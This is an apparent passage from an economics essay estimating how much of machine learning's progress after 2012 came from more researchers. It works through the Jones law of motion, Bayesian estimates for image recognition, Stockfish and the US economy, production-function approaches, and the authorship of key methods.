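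The study also related company papers to the computing power behind each year's best-known models. The computing power series has only one value per year and rises steeply after 2012, so anything else in AI that rose over the same period would fit almost equally well. The wording of abstracts is more informative. At AAAI, a general AI conference, companies used terms such as "convolutional neural network" more often, while universities ranked 301–500 wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation. Access to chips therefore probably helped determine who gained from deep learning, whatever started the boom.

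### New companies after 2012

In *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, Yan and Zhou (2026) looked for an effect on the founding of companies. Using job histories from a 2% sample of American LinkedIn users, they compared people from industries where AI could affect much of the work, such as finance and information, with people from less exposed industries. They assigned people to industries by their jobs before 2012, so nobody could enter the exposed group by moving into AI afterwards.

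In the sample as a whole, the rate at which people founded their first company barely changed relative to the less exposed industries, but among people with research experience it rose by 58%. The plausible range is wide, from roughly 10% to 100%, and the estimate falls to about 42% if each industry is allowed its own underlying trend. The increase was largest among people with five to 14 years of work experience and close to zero among those with less than five.

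These results support the view that deep learning created opportunities mainly for people with technical training, but they are weak evidence about machine learning research. Yan and Zhou count anyone whose job title includes a word such as "engineer" or "developer" as a researcher, and the new companies may not have used AI. Cloud computing and smartphone apps were also making it easier for engineers in finance and information to start companies during these years, so 58% is probably too high an estimate of deep learning's contribution.

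Even a correct estimate of the number of companies would not directly measure research labour. A machine learning researcher who leaves a laboratory to run a company may do less research, though the company may hire other researchers. The number of companies is also a poor measure of investment, since one large start-up can raise more than a thousand small ones.

### Why this result persuaded funders

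Koch and Peterson argue that AlexNet persuaded people outside the field because the ImageNet challenge was a benchmark, meaning a shared test with a fixed task, fixed data and a numerical score. A manager who cannot judge a new method can still see that its error is ten percentage points lower than any other entry's.

Funders had not always had such evidence. For much of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. Some of its managers lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers seemed and how other researchers reacted. After AI failed to deliver what its leaders had promised, DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed in 1985 that researchers compete for funding on data they had not seen.

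The first contest, in speech recognition, took place in 1987. A statistical program narrowly beat one that followed hand-written rules, and it won clearly the next year. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but the scores settled the dispute after years of argument. Similar contests spread to other areas of AI, and companies began to sponsor them. In 2009, for example, Netflix paid $1 million to the winners of a contest to improve its film recommendations.

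AlexNet particularly benefited from this way of judging research because its design contained little new theory. Koch and Peterson describe it as nearly identical in structure to a network LeCun built in 1989, but far larger and run on graphics cards. Specialists looking for a new idea might have ignored it, as they had ignored earlier neural networks, but they could not easily dismiss its score.

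A good benchmark score was not enough by itself to cause the surge, however. Dotan and Milli point out that a Swiss team under Jürgen Schmidhuber won four computer vision contests with neural networks between May 2011 and September 2012, with much less effect on the field. They attribute the difference partly to ImageNet's size. The 2010 ImageNet contest used about 1.46 million photographs in 1,000 classes, while PASCAL VOC, then the better-established contest, had fewer than 20,000 in 20 classes. Success on so many kinds of objects made it easier to believe that the same method would work elsewhere.

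That belief went beyond the evidence at the time. As late as 2019, researchers at a leading computer vision conference noted that nobody had systematically tested whether better ImageNet models also did better on other vision tasks. Companies that invested in 2013 were betting that the success would spread, and earlier results in speech gave them some reason to expect it.

Koch and Peterson's explanation is plausible but hard to test. Their interviews took place years later, when everyone knew that deep learning had succeeded, and there is no comparable field without benchmarks. Benchmarks had also existed for 25 years without causing a boom of this size, so they can explain why people believed the result quickly, but not why the result was so good.

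### Timing, size and direction

Early success could have affected when the surge began, how large it became, and which branch of machine learning gained most. The evidence for these three effects differs a good deal.

AlexNet probably brought the surge forward by a few years at most. The photographs, chips and training procedure were available, Schmidhuber's team was winning contests, and several large companies already had working speech recognisers. Another team would probably have had a similar success on ImageNet within one to three years, though nobody can test this.

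NeurIPS attendance illustrates how much such a delay would matter. If attendance had kept growing at its old rate of 11% a year until 2014, and only then at the boom's 34%, it would have reached about 8,900 in 2019. Actual attendance that year was 13,000, and without the boom it would have been about 3,500. In this example, AlexNet's timing accounts for about 4,100 of the 9,500 people above the old trend. With a one-year delay, the figure is about 2,200. The difference would probably have shrunk after 2019 as growth slowed, because a field that started later could have caught up.

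The effect on the number of machine learning researchers reflects all of deep learning's successes, not just AlexNet. At the normal growth rate of about 10% a year, that number would have almost doubled between 2012 and 2019. At the estimated 15 to 30% a year, it became 2.7 to 6.3 times as large. Growth above the normal rate therefore accounts for 43% to 82% of the researchers added.

Deep learning's success probably caused most of this additional growth. But demand for data specialists was also rising and chips were getting cheaper, so growth might have exceeded 10% anyway. The causes also depended on each other. If companies needed both a working method and enough money to expand, removing either would have prevented the same hiring. Each could then be responsible for the whole increase, and it would make no sense to divide the increase into shares that add up to 100%.

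There is no estimate for investment comparable to the one for company papers. The DNNresearch auction took place about two months after the contest and was almost certainly a response to it. Later spending is harder to attribute, because Google and Facebook were growing fast and would probably have spent more on some kind of machine learning anyway.

The best-documented effect of deep learning's early success is on which methods researchers worked on. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates for several machine learning methods from about 90,000 papers. Deep learning papers surged in 2013, while the rates for other methods stayed roughly flat, so their share of the growing field fell. Much of the first surge must have come from researchers already in the field, because new doctoral students could not have written many papers so soon after that success.

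Other machine learning methods had been fashionable before deep learning. Decision trees were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s, support vector machines (classifiers that separate two groups of examples by the widest possible gap) in the mid-1990s, and certain Bayesian methods in the 2000s. These methods gained less from large datasets and graphics chips than neural networks did. If one of them had still been dominant when internet companies expanded their research, the companies might have hired many of the same people but would have had less reason to keep buying computing power.

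## How can the share of progress due to more researchers be calculated?

Some of the progress after 2012 would have happened even if nobody had joined the field, because the existing researchers would have kept working. To calculate how much the growth in research input added, an analyst has to estimate how much progress the field would have made if input had stayed at its 2012 level. The usual tool is an equation that economists developed to explain economic growth.

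### The Jones law of motion

In the early 1990s, several economic models implied that a country with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this, and modified one of the models to fit. Erdil and colleagues apply his equation, the Jones law of motion, to software:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

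A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. Dividing dA/dt by A gives the growth rate, or the proportional gain per year. I is research input, and θ (theta) is a productivity constant. With a higher θ, efficiency grows faster for the same input and level of efficiency.

The duplication exponent, λ (lambda), determines how strongly the growth rate responds to more input. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input raises the growth rate by only 41% (2^0.5 = 1.41), because some of the added researchers repeat each other's work. If λ is 0, more input does not change the growth rate.

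The depletion exponent, β (beta), determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. If β is 0, improvements never get harder to find. An earlier model by the economist Paul Romer set β to 0 and λ to 1, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate.

Computer chips illustrate why Romer's values don't fit. The density of chips doubled about every two years for decades, but Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that sustaining this pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. With Romer's values, progress should have sped up by the same factor. The Jones law can reproduce the steady pace if β is above 0, with growing difficulty cancelling the gain from added researchers,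 or if β and λ are both 0, with added researchers contributing nothing. The steady pace alone therefore can't show how much the added researchers contributed, and the same problem arises in machine learning.

### Steady growth and the ratio r

The law also describes how the growth rate changes over time. Taking logarithms of both sides, with g_A for the growth rate of efficiency, gives:

ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

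From one year to the next, ln A rises by g_A and ln I rises by g_I, the growth rate of input. If θ is constant, the proportional change in g_A per year is therefore:

λ g_I − β g_A

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a more general version of this expression, in which the exponents may vary. The first term is the gain from added input and the second is the loss from depletion. In steady growth the two cancel, so λ g_I = β g_A, and rearranging gives the returns to research effort:

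r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

An analyst can thus estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For image recognition from 2012 to 2022, efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 0.924 a year and the number of authors, the measure of input, grew at 0.637. This gives an r of 1.45, meaning that efficiency doubled 1.45 times for each doubling of input.

Efficiency doubled 1.45 times for each doubling of input, but this ratio held while both were growing and does not describe what would happen if one of them stopped. The number of authors doubled 9.2 times in those ten years, and 9.2 × 1.45 is 13.3, which is the total number of times efficiency doubled. If each doubling of input had caused 1.45 doublings of efficiency, growth in input would account for all the progress, and the people already working on image recognition in 2012 would have discovered nothing in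 a decade if nobody had joined them.

### Freezing the input

Suppose that input had stayed at its 2012 level. Set efficiency in 2012 to 1, so that A(0) = 1. At that moment the term A^(−β) is also 1, and the growth rate equals θ times the starting input raised to the power λ. If growth was already steady, this starting rate is the observed g_A. With input frozen, only A can change after that, so the law becomes:

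dA/dt = g_A A^(1−β)

Multiplying both sides by βA^(β−1) turns the left side into the rate of change of A^β and the right side into a constant, β g_A. A^β therefore rises by the same amount every year. After T years it equals 1 + β g_A T, and so:

A(T) = (1 + β g_A T)^(1/β)

Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, find the same path for knowledge in Jones's economic model when the labour force is constant. They show that development slows but does not stop, because the growth rate falls more slowly as it gets smaller and never reaches zero. An earlier paper had said that development in this case "grinds to a halt". If β is 1, for example, efficiency rises by the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

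The share of progress is easiest to interpret in logarithms, by counting doublings. Efficiency improvements multiply, so a method that halves the computing power needed adds one doubling no matter when researchers find it. Suppose efficiency rises 10,000-fold, but would have risen 100-fold if research input had stayed constant. Constant input would then have produced only 1% of the final level but half of the doublings.

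Actual logarithmic progress over T years is g_A T. With frozen input it is ln(1 + β g_A T)/β. If x stands for β g_A T, the share of progress that would still have occurred is:

ln(1 + x)/x

The rest is due to growth in input. The share that would still have occurred is close to 100% when x is small and close to zero when x is very large.

### Image recognition, 2012 to 2022

Efficiency in image recognition doubled every nine months, which amounts to 13.3 doublings in ten years, or about a 10,300-fold gain. The table applies the formula with three values of β. The middle value is Erdil and colleagues' estimate for image recognition, and the others are the ends of its 90% range. The second column gives the λ that each β requires if r is 1.45.

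| β | λ | Gain with frozen input | Doublings with frozen input (actual: 13.3) | Share of logarithmic progress due to growth in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.224 | 0.32 | 150-fold | 7.2 | 46% |
| 0.985 | 1.43 | 10-fold | 3.4 | 75% |
| 4.05 | 5.87 | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 90% |

For the middle row, x is 0.985 × 0.924 × 10 = 9.10. The natural logarithm of 10.10 is 2.31, and 2.31 ÷ 9.10 is 0.25, so a quarter of the doublings would have happened even if input had stayed at its 2012 level. At that level, doubling efficiency once more from 2022 would have taken about 11 years. It would have taken 2.5 years with β at 0.224 and about 160 years with β at 4.05.

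All three rows exactly match the observed growth in efficiency and authors, and all have the same r. Knowing r is therefore not enough to determine the share of progress due to more input, because that share also depends on β. If β and λ both approach 0 while r stays at 1.45, the share due to growth in input also approaches 0.

More years of data do not help to estimate λ and β separately if growth stays steady, since every year repeats the same relation between the two growth rates. Real data can come close to steady growth. In a US economic series that Erdil and colleagues examined, the correlation between researchers and productivity was 0.974, and they calculate that its 67 yearly observations were worth only about three for separating λ from β. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the same limit in a model of AI research, where growth rates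 identify ratios of the exponents but not the exponents themselves.

Outside knowledge about λ can narrow the range. In steady growth, β g_A equals λ g_I, so x also equals λ g_I T and can be calculated from λ instead of β. The bottom row requires a λ of 5.87, which means that doubling the input would make progress almost 60 times as fast, and that is very hard to believe. Tadepalli caps λ at 1, on the view that parallel work can overlap but does not make each researcher more productive. If r is 1.45, this keeps β at or below 0.69. Efficiency would then have risen at least 18-fold even with frozen input, and growth in input would account for at most 69% of the progress. But researchers can also help one another, for instance by sharing software, so a λ slightly above 1 is possible.

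The share also depends on the length of the period. With β at 0.985, growth in input accounts for 75% of progress over ten years but would account for 84% over 20, because the original researchers would fall further behind each year.

### Steady growth and the measure of input

The frozen-input formula needs the growth rate at the start of the period, but the nine-month doubling time is an average over ten years. The two rates are the same only if efficiency was already growing steadily in 2012, which is doubtful for a method that almost nobody in computer vision had used before that year. If efficiency was growing at half the average rate in 2012, the starting rate is 0.462. With β at 0.985, frozen input would have yielded a 5.7-fold gain, and growth in input would account for 81% of the progress instead of 75%. If the starting rate was twice the average, because AlexNet had left many easy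 improvements to make, the share would be 68%.

The formula also treats the exponents as constant, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that some kinds of efficiency have a ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed, so depletion must become much stronger as the program approaches that limit.

A more basic problem with measuring input is that I does not appear in the final formula. Once an analyst has chosen β, the 75% covers growth in all research inputs, including experiment compute and data. All of it could be attributed to more researchers only if the other inputs had stayed constant, and they did not.

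Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs by weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. This works if laboratories divide their money so that an extra dollar adds about as much whether it pays for staff or chips. If staff grew by 20% a year and took up 40% of spending, while experiment compute grew by 80% and took up the other 60%, total input would have grown by 56% a year (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 80). Staff would have contributed 8 of those 56 percentage points.

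There is no agreed way to count experiment compute either. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers counting the near-frontier experiments a company can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute needed to train a leading model. If both rise tenfold, the company's research input rises tenfold when measured by research compute but stays the same when measured by the number of these experiments.

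Errors in measuring input matter most when the analyst starts from λ. Suppose λ is 1. If input grew by 89% a year, as the narrow count of authors implies, growth in input accounts for 69% of progress over ten years. The share is 51% if input grew by 30% a year and 37% if it grew by 15%. Growth of 15% to 30% a year is the range estimated earlier for the number of machine learning researchers from 2012 to 2019.

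Freezing the input is only one possible comparison, because the field was already growing by about 10% a year before AlexNet and would probably have continued to grow. The derivation also works for a growing input, since the yearly rise in A^β is proportional to I^λ whatever path the input takes. If β is 0.985 and input had grown by 10% a year from 2012, efficiency would have risen about 21-fold, instead of 10-fold with frozen input. Growth in input beyond 10% a year would then account for 67% of the progress. This is a better estimate of the surge's effect than 75%, which is the effect of all growth in input after 2012.

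### When a new method raises θ

All the calculations so far hold θ constant, but a new method could raise it. AlexNet introduced computer vision researchers to a type of network that few of them had tried to improve. Better designs and training procedures may have become easier to find at the same time as more people began looking for them.

An analyst who assumes a constant θ would credit the newcomers with both effects. Suppose research input and the growth rate of efficiency both triple in two years, a period short enough for depletion to be ignored. These figures are consistent with different values of λ. If θ stayed constant, λ is 1 and the added input explains the whole increase. If the new method doubled θ, the method accounts for 63% of the increase on a logarithmic scale (ln 2 ÷ ln 3), and λ is 0.37. If the method tripled θ, λ is 0 and the newcomers contributed nothing.

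A single jump in θ could produce the whole 10,300-fold gain with no growth in input. If β is 0.224, input stays at its 2012 level, and θ jumps to 3.3 times the value used to calculate the table, the first doubling takes about three months and the last one before 2022 takes about 20 months. The average over the decade is nine months. Someone who knows only that average cannot distinguish this history from steady growth driven by more researchers.

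A single jump can explain less when depletion is stronger. With β at 0.985, efficiency would have had to double within the first ten hours to reach the same total, which did not happen. If β is close to 1, something must have kept growing throughout the decade.

Rises in θ could still explain that, if new ideas kept arriving from other areas of research. If θ grows at a rate g_θ, steady growth requires β g_A = λ g_I + g_θ. Dividing g_A by g_I then overstates r, because part of g_A is due to the growth in θ. For example, if β is 0.985 and the rise in θ offsets half of the depletion, the true r is 0.72 instead of 1.45, and growth in input accounts for 42% of the progress instead of 75%.

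The efficiency of the chess program Stockfish jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues measured input by the number of tests that developers ran on new versions. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of about 2.4. When they fitted the whole series with a model that allows for sudden jumps, they got an r of only 0.825. The 2020 jump is probably one reason for the difference, though dividing the growth rates can also go wrong when λ is small.

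### Timing data

An analyst needs efficiency measurements from several dates within the decade to distinguish a jump in θ from the effect of more researchers. One way is to train models with the best methods of each year to the same error and record how much computing power each one uses. In the example with a single jump, half of the doublings occur in the first 2.6 years, so efficiency would have risen about 100-fold by then, compared with 11-fold under steady growth. An analyst could distinguish these two cases even with rough measurements.

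When people joined also matters. Newcomers arrived gradually over several years, and a new doctoral student takes time to produce useful results. If newcomers caused the faster progress, the growth rate of efficiency should have risen after their numbers increased. If the new method caused it, the growth rate should have risen as soon as researchers adopted the method, then fallen as they used up the easy improvements.

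A slowdown in hiring would be especially informative, because there is no obvious reason for θ to fall at the same time. Suppose the growth rate of input suddenly drops by 0.3, from 0.637 to 0.337 a year. The growth rate of efficiency, given by the expression λ g_I − β g_A, then starts to fall at a rate of 0.3λ, which is 43% a year if λ is 1.43 but only about 10% a year if λ is 0.32. A few years of good data after such a slowdown could therefore distinguish between the first two rows of the table, which a decade of steady growth cannot do.

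Comparing fields could also help, since speech recognition, image recognition and computer chess adopted neural networks in different years. If efficiency began improving faster in each field soon after adoption, before many people had moved in, a jump in θ would be the more likely explanation. This test works only for the first year or two, because the method's success then attracts more researchers and timing can no longer separate their effect from that of θ.

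## What do the estimates say about how much of the progress came from more researchers?

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Erdil's co-authors, found in a 2020 master's thesis that the number of people publishing on computer vision rose about tenfold with no visible increase in the rate of progress. He compared the best results on 93 benchmarks, 56 of them in computer vision, with the number of different authors who had published in each area. Clancy notes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that the result also held for language processing and for machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule.

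If ten times as many authors make the same progress, research productivity has fallen by 90%. Besiroglu's estimates of the fall range from 4% to 26%, which only makes sense if they are yearly rates. A 90% fall takes about eight years at 26% a year and 56 years at 4%. At the lower rate, a tenfold rise in authors over 15 years would have sped up progress about fivefold, which should have been easy to see. The 4% estimate can therefore apply only where the number of authors grew slowly.

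As with computer chips, this steady pace can be read in two very different ways. If improvements became harder to find, the surge prevented a slowdown. The frozen-input formula attributes 48% of the progress to the added authors if the duplication exponent, λ, is 1, and 33% if it is 0.5, however many years the tenfold rise took.

Alternatively, the added authors may have mattered little, and progress may have come mostly from faster chips or from a small group of people who would have done the same work anyway. λ would then be close to zero, and so would the share of progress that came from more researchers. A λ of exactly zero is hard to believe for a field that had about 50 experts in early 2014, by Bengio's count, but Besiroglu's comparison cannot rule out a small value.

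### Constant growth as a yardstick

Whether progress kept its pace also depends on how one measures it. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses the odds of a correct answer, which are the share of answers that are right divided by the share that are wrong. Raising a model's accuracy from 90% to 95% adds only five percentage points but slightly more than doubles the odds, from 9 to 19.

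The choice of measure changes how much the ImageNet winners' progress appears to have slowed. The winning error fell by about 4.9 percentage points a year between 2012 and 2014 and by about 1.5 points a year between 2014 and 2017, a slowdown of 69%. The odds of a correct classification grew at a continuous rate of 50% a year in the first period and 38% in the second, a slowdown of about a quarter. As the number of researchers grew, research productivity therefore appears to have fallen much more steeply when progress is measured in percentage points than when it is measured in odds.

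Economists have had the same argument about technology in general. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in many areas besides computer chips and concluded that ideas were getting harder to find. Clancy estimates that research effort on corn rose between sixfold and more than twentyfold, depending on which research is included, while yields grew no faster than before.

Critics object that constant percentage growth is the wrong way to measure research productivity. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Because yields were rising, the annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1% over the period. Bloom and colleagues count this as a decline in research productivity, while the critics say productivity did not change.

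Clancy gives two replies. The first is that growth models predict constant percentage growth from a constant amount of research effort, because researchers' tools improve along with the rest of the economy. The data contradict that prediction. The second is that people are used to percentage growth. They expect computers to keep doubling in speed, and sustaining that has taken more and more effort.

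The critics may be right about the word "harder", but that would not change the answer about added researchers. Suppose ten cooks each invent one recipe a year, starting from a book of 100. The book grows by 10% in the first year, and keeping up that rate takes 10% more cooks each year. After 20 years the book has about 670 recipes. With only the original ten cooks, it would have 300. Recipes never became harder to invent, but the added cooks account for 42% of the book's growth on a logarithmic scale. In the Jones law, this is the case where λ and β are both 1.

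Another objection is that much of the research aims to improve something other than the chosen measure. Clancy answers that for corn, the share of research devoted to yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95% to explain the figures, which seems too much. The equivalent fall for computer vision is 90%, but this is more plausible than it is for corn, because many people who publish on deep learning apply known networks to medical scans or satellite pictures and never try to beat a benchmark. If half of the later authors did such work and none of the earlier ones did, the effective increase was fivefold.

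Guzey and Rischel, two critics of Bloom's work, argue that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology, which data on a single existing technology miss. Bloom and colleagues had also looked at broader measures, such as years of life saved by all of medicine and the sales of whole companies, and found a similar decline in research productivity. The objection has some force in machine learning, where a benchmark for sorting photographs recorded the switch to neural networks but could not record their spread to translation or conversation.

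### Image recognition and the choice of starting assumptions

Erdil and colleagues based their estimates for image recognition on a single observation, that efficiency doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and on the growth in the number of authors. One observation cannot determine several unknowns, so they used Bayesian inference. They started with a wide range of possible values for each exponent and gave more weight to the values that made the observation likely.

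The table shows their results for two areas of machine learning, a chess program and the US economy. The figures in brackets are 90% intervals in the first two rows and standard errors in the others. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance.

| Area | Measure of input | Returns to research effort, r | Duplication exponent, λ | Depletion exponent, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
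| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.02) | 0.99 (0.22 to 4.05) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.65) | 1.02 (0.21 to 3.91) |
| Stockfish (chess) | Tests per day | 0.83 (± 0.15) | 0.39 (± 0.08) | 0.48 (± 0.07) |
| US economy | Researchers | 0.25 (± 0.06 if λ is above 0) | 1.33 (± 0.82) | 5.42 (± 2.51) |

In computer vision, the observation narrowed the interval for r from 0.03 to 37.5 under the starting assumptions to 0.82 to 2.42. The median of 1.44 is almost the same as the 1.45 obtained by simply dividing the growth rates.

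Erdil and colleagues learned much less about β. Their starting assumption had a median of 1, and the final median is 0.985, although the interval narrowed. The 75% share calculated earlier for growth in research input used this β, so it rests largely on the starting assumption, which they chose because it was fairly uninformative. If they had started with a median of 0.3, both the estimate of β and the share would probably have been lower. The wider range of 46% to 90% better reflects the data, but it depends on the same starting assumptions.

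The count of authors is another weak point. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds estimates of r on both sides of 1, including for language models. It also points out that counts of papers in one area omit ideas from other areas. Counts of a company's own staff omit what the company learns from universities.

### Why more years of data did not settle the US case

Erdil and colleagues had much more data for the American economy, with yearly figures from 1948 to 2014. They measured output by total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year, while the number of researchers grew by 5.15%. Even with this much data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect.

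The reason is that the number of researchers and the level of productivity both grew almost exponentially, so a regression cannot separate their effects. Raising λ by 1 makes the predicted growth rate rise by an extra 5.15% of its own level each year. Raising β by 3.65 lowers it by the same amount (3.65 × 1.41 = 5.15), so the two changes cancel.

Setting both exponents to zero therefore fits such data exactly as well as a λ of 1 with a β of 3.65, or a λ of 2 with a β of 7.3. Researchers contribute nothing if both exponents are zero, but under the other two settings the economy would have slowed sharply without more of them. Departures from steady growth could distinguish these cases, but the American data contain few.

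Erdil and colleagues refitted their model 100 times to resampled data, and six of the fits gave a negative λ, which would mean that more researchers slow progress. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.13, so a series like this could quite easily arise even if researchers had no effect. A λ of 2 also fits the data, so the effect has not been shown to be zero, but anyone who believes that researchers drove American productivity must have reasons other than this estimate.

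The same problem is worse in machine learning, because the data series cover about a decade instead of 67 years, and only an average growth rate is available for most areas.

### The chess program Stockfish

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, offers better data because its inputs rose and fell while the program kept improving. Volunteers lend their computers to play test games between versions, and the developers keep the changes that win. Erdil and colleagues had daily counts of completed tests and 255 measurements of the program's strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted playing strength into efficiency using the gain the program gets from faster hardware, counting about 100 rating points as a doubling of efficiency.

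These data made it possible to estimate λ and β separately. The estimate of λ was 0.39, which means that doubling the number of tests makes progress 31% faster. The p-value for the hypothesis of no effect was 0.004, much stronger evidence than in the American data. But when the model was fitted to the first 80% of the observations and used to predict the rest, it did only slightly better than one in which tests had no effect.

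Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by the 23% annual growth in tests gave an r of 2.4 instead of 0.83, because this method assumes steady growth, which Stockfish had not reached. With an r of 0.83, the growth in tests could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. The rest came from the sudden gain in 2020 and from easier improvements that were running out, but simple division attributes that to the growth in tests too.

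The number of Stockfish tests rose about tenfold over 11 years. The fitted exponents imply that if testing had stayed at its 2013 level, about 82% of the improvement, counted in doublings, would still have occurred. Growth in testing therefore accounts for a little under a fifth of the improvement, far less than the lowest figure for image recognition.

Applying this share directly to machine learning would be a mistake. Tests are a form of experiment compute, so λ here measures what additional computing does for a small group of developers and does not account for how many developers there are. People may also have lent more computers when a new idea looked promising, which would make the tests seem more useful than they were. Or they may have run more tests when progress was stuck, which would make the tests seem less useful. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this and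 found none. Still, Stockfish is their only case where the data themselves provide much information about λ, and the estimated value is well below 1.

### A labour share of 0.8

A different approach assigns fixed weights to people and computers. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, describe AI research with a production function that economists use for ordinary industries:

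Y = A K^0.2 L^0.8

Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people and A is overall productivity. The exponents are elasticities, so a 10% increase in people raises output by about 8%, and a 10% increase in computing power by about 2%.

The formula explains why the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents in the data doubled only about every ten years, even though computing power doubled about every two years for decades. Over ten years, computing power doubles five times and becomes 32 times as large. Raising 32 to the power of 0.2 gives 2, so output doubles once.

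But in this calculation computing power produces the entire doubling and researchers produce none of it, even though their exponent is four times as large. The exponent is an elasticity, which measures how strongly output responds to an input. An input's contribution to growth is its elasticity multiplied by its own growth, so an elasticity of 0.8 contributes nothing if the number of researchers does not change. Douglas and Verstyuk measure labour by the number of American computer scientists and systems analysts, which grew much more slowly after 2000. Machine learning researchers were a small part of that occupation, and their number grew far faster.

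The table applies the formula to the 15% to 30% yearly growth in machine learning researchers estimated above for 2012 to 2019 and holds productivity constant. It uses two growth rates for computing power. The faster one is the growth in computing used to train leading models between 2010 and 2022, which Douglas and Verstyuk cite as a sign that AI's share of the world's computing was rising.

| Growth in researchers | Computing power doubles every | Output doubles every | Share of growth due to added researchers |
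|---|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 2 years | 10 years | 0% |
| 15% a year | 2 years | 3.8 years | 62% |
| 30% a year | 2 years | 2.5 years | 75% |
| 15% a year | 6 months | 1.8 years | 29% |
| 30% a year | 6 months | 1.4 years | 43% |

Performance on benchmarks rises faster than the number of papers. Douglas and Verstyuk combined 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets into an index, much as a stock market index combines share prices. The index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. They suggest that AI's use of computing power must have grown faster than their series shows, but the third row of the table shows that faster growth in the number of researchers would explain the index's growth equally well. The index also rises when researchers add benchmarks or beat more of the existing ones, so it may partly measure how many people are taking part.

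Douglas and Verstyuk took the value of 0.8 from outside AI, using 2017 accounts for American companies that sell research and development services, where staff pay made up about 80% of value added. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they assume that an input's share of spending reflects what it contributes. They present it as a strength that they did not adjust the number to fit AI progress. This protects them against overfitting, but the good fit is still weak evidence for 0.8, because almost any steadily growing formula with roughly the right slope would follow their series.

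Most research services companies in 2017 were not training large neural networks. At Anthropic in 2026, by the figures given earlier, computing cost over six times as much as staff. If half of that computing was used to serve customers, staff would account for about a quarter of the remaining spending, and the same method would give labour an elasticity of roughly 0.25 instead of 0.8. For AlexNet, which needed a year of a student's time and two graphics cards, the method would give a value close to 1. It is therefore hard to defend using a single elasticity for the whole period.

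Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the weights from machine learning itself. They collected 136 image classification and object detection results from papers published between 2012 and 2021, and measured how far each model improved on the baselines of its time. They related this improvement to the computing power used and to the authors' "human capital", a score for the team's research ability. The score came from a neural network trained on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict how well a new paper would do from its authors' records, such as earlier publications and citations.

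Doubling a team's human capital was associated with 21% to 23% faster improvement, and doubling its computing power with 11% to 13%. These figures correspond to elasticities of 0.28 to 0.30 for human capital and 0.15 to 0.18 for computing power. Labour makes up about 65% of the two elasticities combined, somewhat less than the 80% that Douglas and Verstyuk assume. The absolute difference is much larger, since labour's elasticity of about 0.3 is less than half the 0.8 they assume.

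These estimates compare stronger and weaker teams working in the same year, so they do not show what happens when the number of teams grows. If ten new teams all find the same improvement, each of their papers may report a respectable gain over the baseline, but the field has gained only one idea. Published papers also leave out the teams whose models failed to improve on anything. If the elasticity did apply to the whole field, a tenfold increase in researchers would roughly double the rate of progress, which means about a fifth as much progress per researcher.

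### Who made the main advances

Author lists provide more direct evidence. The surge in researchers is more likely to have mattered if people who entered after 2012 made most of the later advances. For five widely used methods, the table separates authors who were already established in machine learning, vision or language processing before the 2012 contest from those who were new or came from other subjects.

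| Method | First published | Where the authors worked | Already in the field | New or from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | July 2012 | Toronto | Hinton, Srivastava, Krizhevsky, Sutskever, Salakhutdinov | None |
| Adam | December 2014 | Amsterdam, Toronto | Kingma | Ba |
| Batch normalisation | February 2015 | Google | Ioffe | Szegedy |
| Residual networks | December 2015 | Microsoft | He, Sun | Zhang, Ren |
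| Transformer | June 2017 | Google, Toronto | Vaswani, Shazeer, Uszkoreit | Parmar, Jones, Gomez, Kaiser, Polosukhin |

Adam is a training procedure that adapts the size of the changes for each weight separately. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between layers, which speeds up training. Residual networks have connections that skip layers, which allows networks with more than 100 layers to learn. A residual network won the 2015 ImageNet contest.

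Dropout appeared before the ImageNet result, so the surge cannot have contributed to it. For the other four methods, nine of the 16 authors were new or had come from other fields. Christian Szegedy had worked on chip design, and Łukasz Kaiser was a logician. Aidan Gomez worked on the Transformer as an undergraduate intern at Google. Each of the four papers also had at least one established author. This fits the finding by Bao and colleagues that researchers who stayed at the main conferences increasingly worked with new co-authors.

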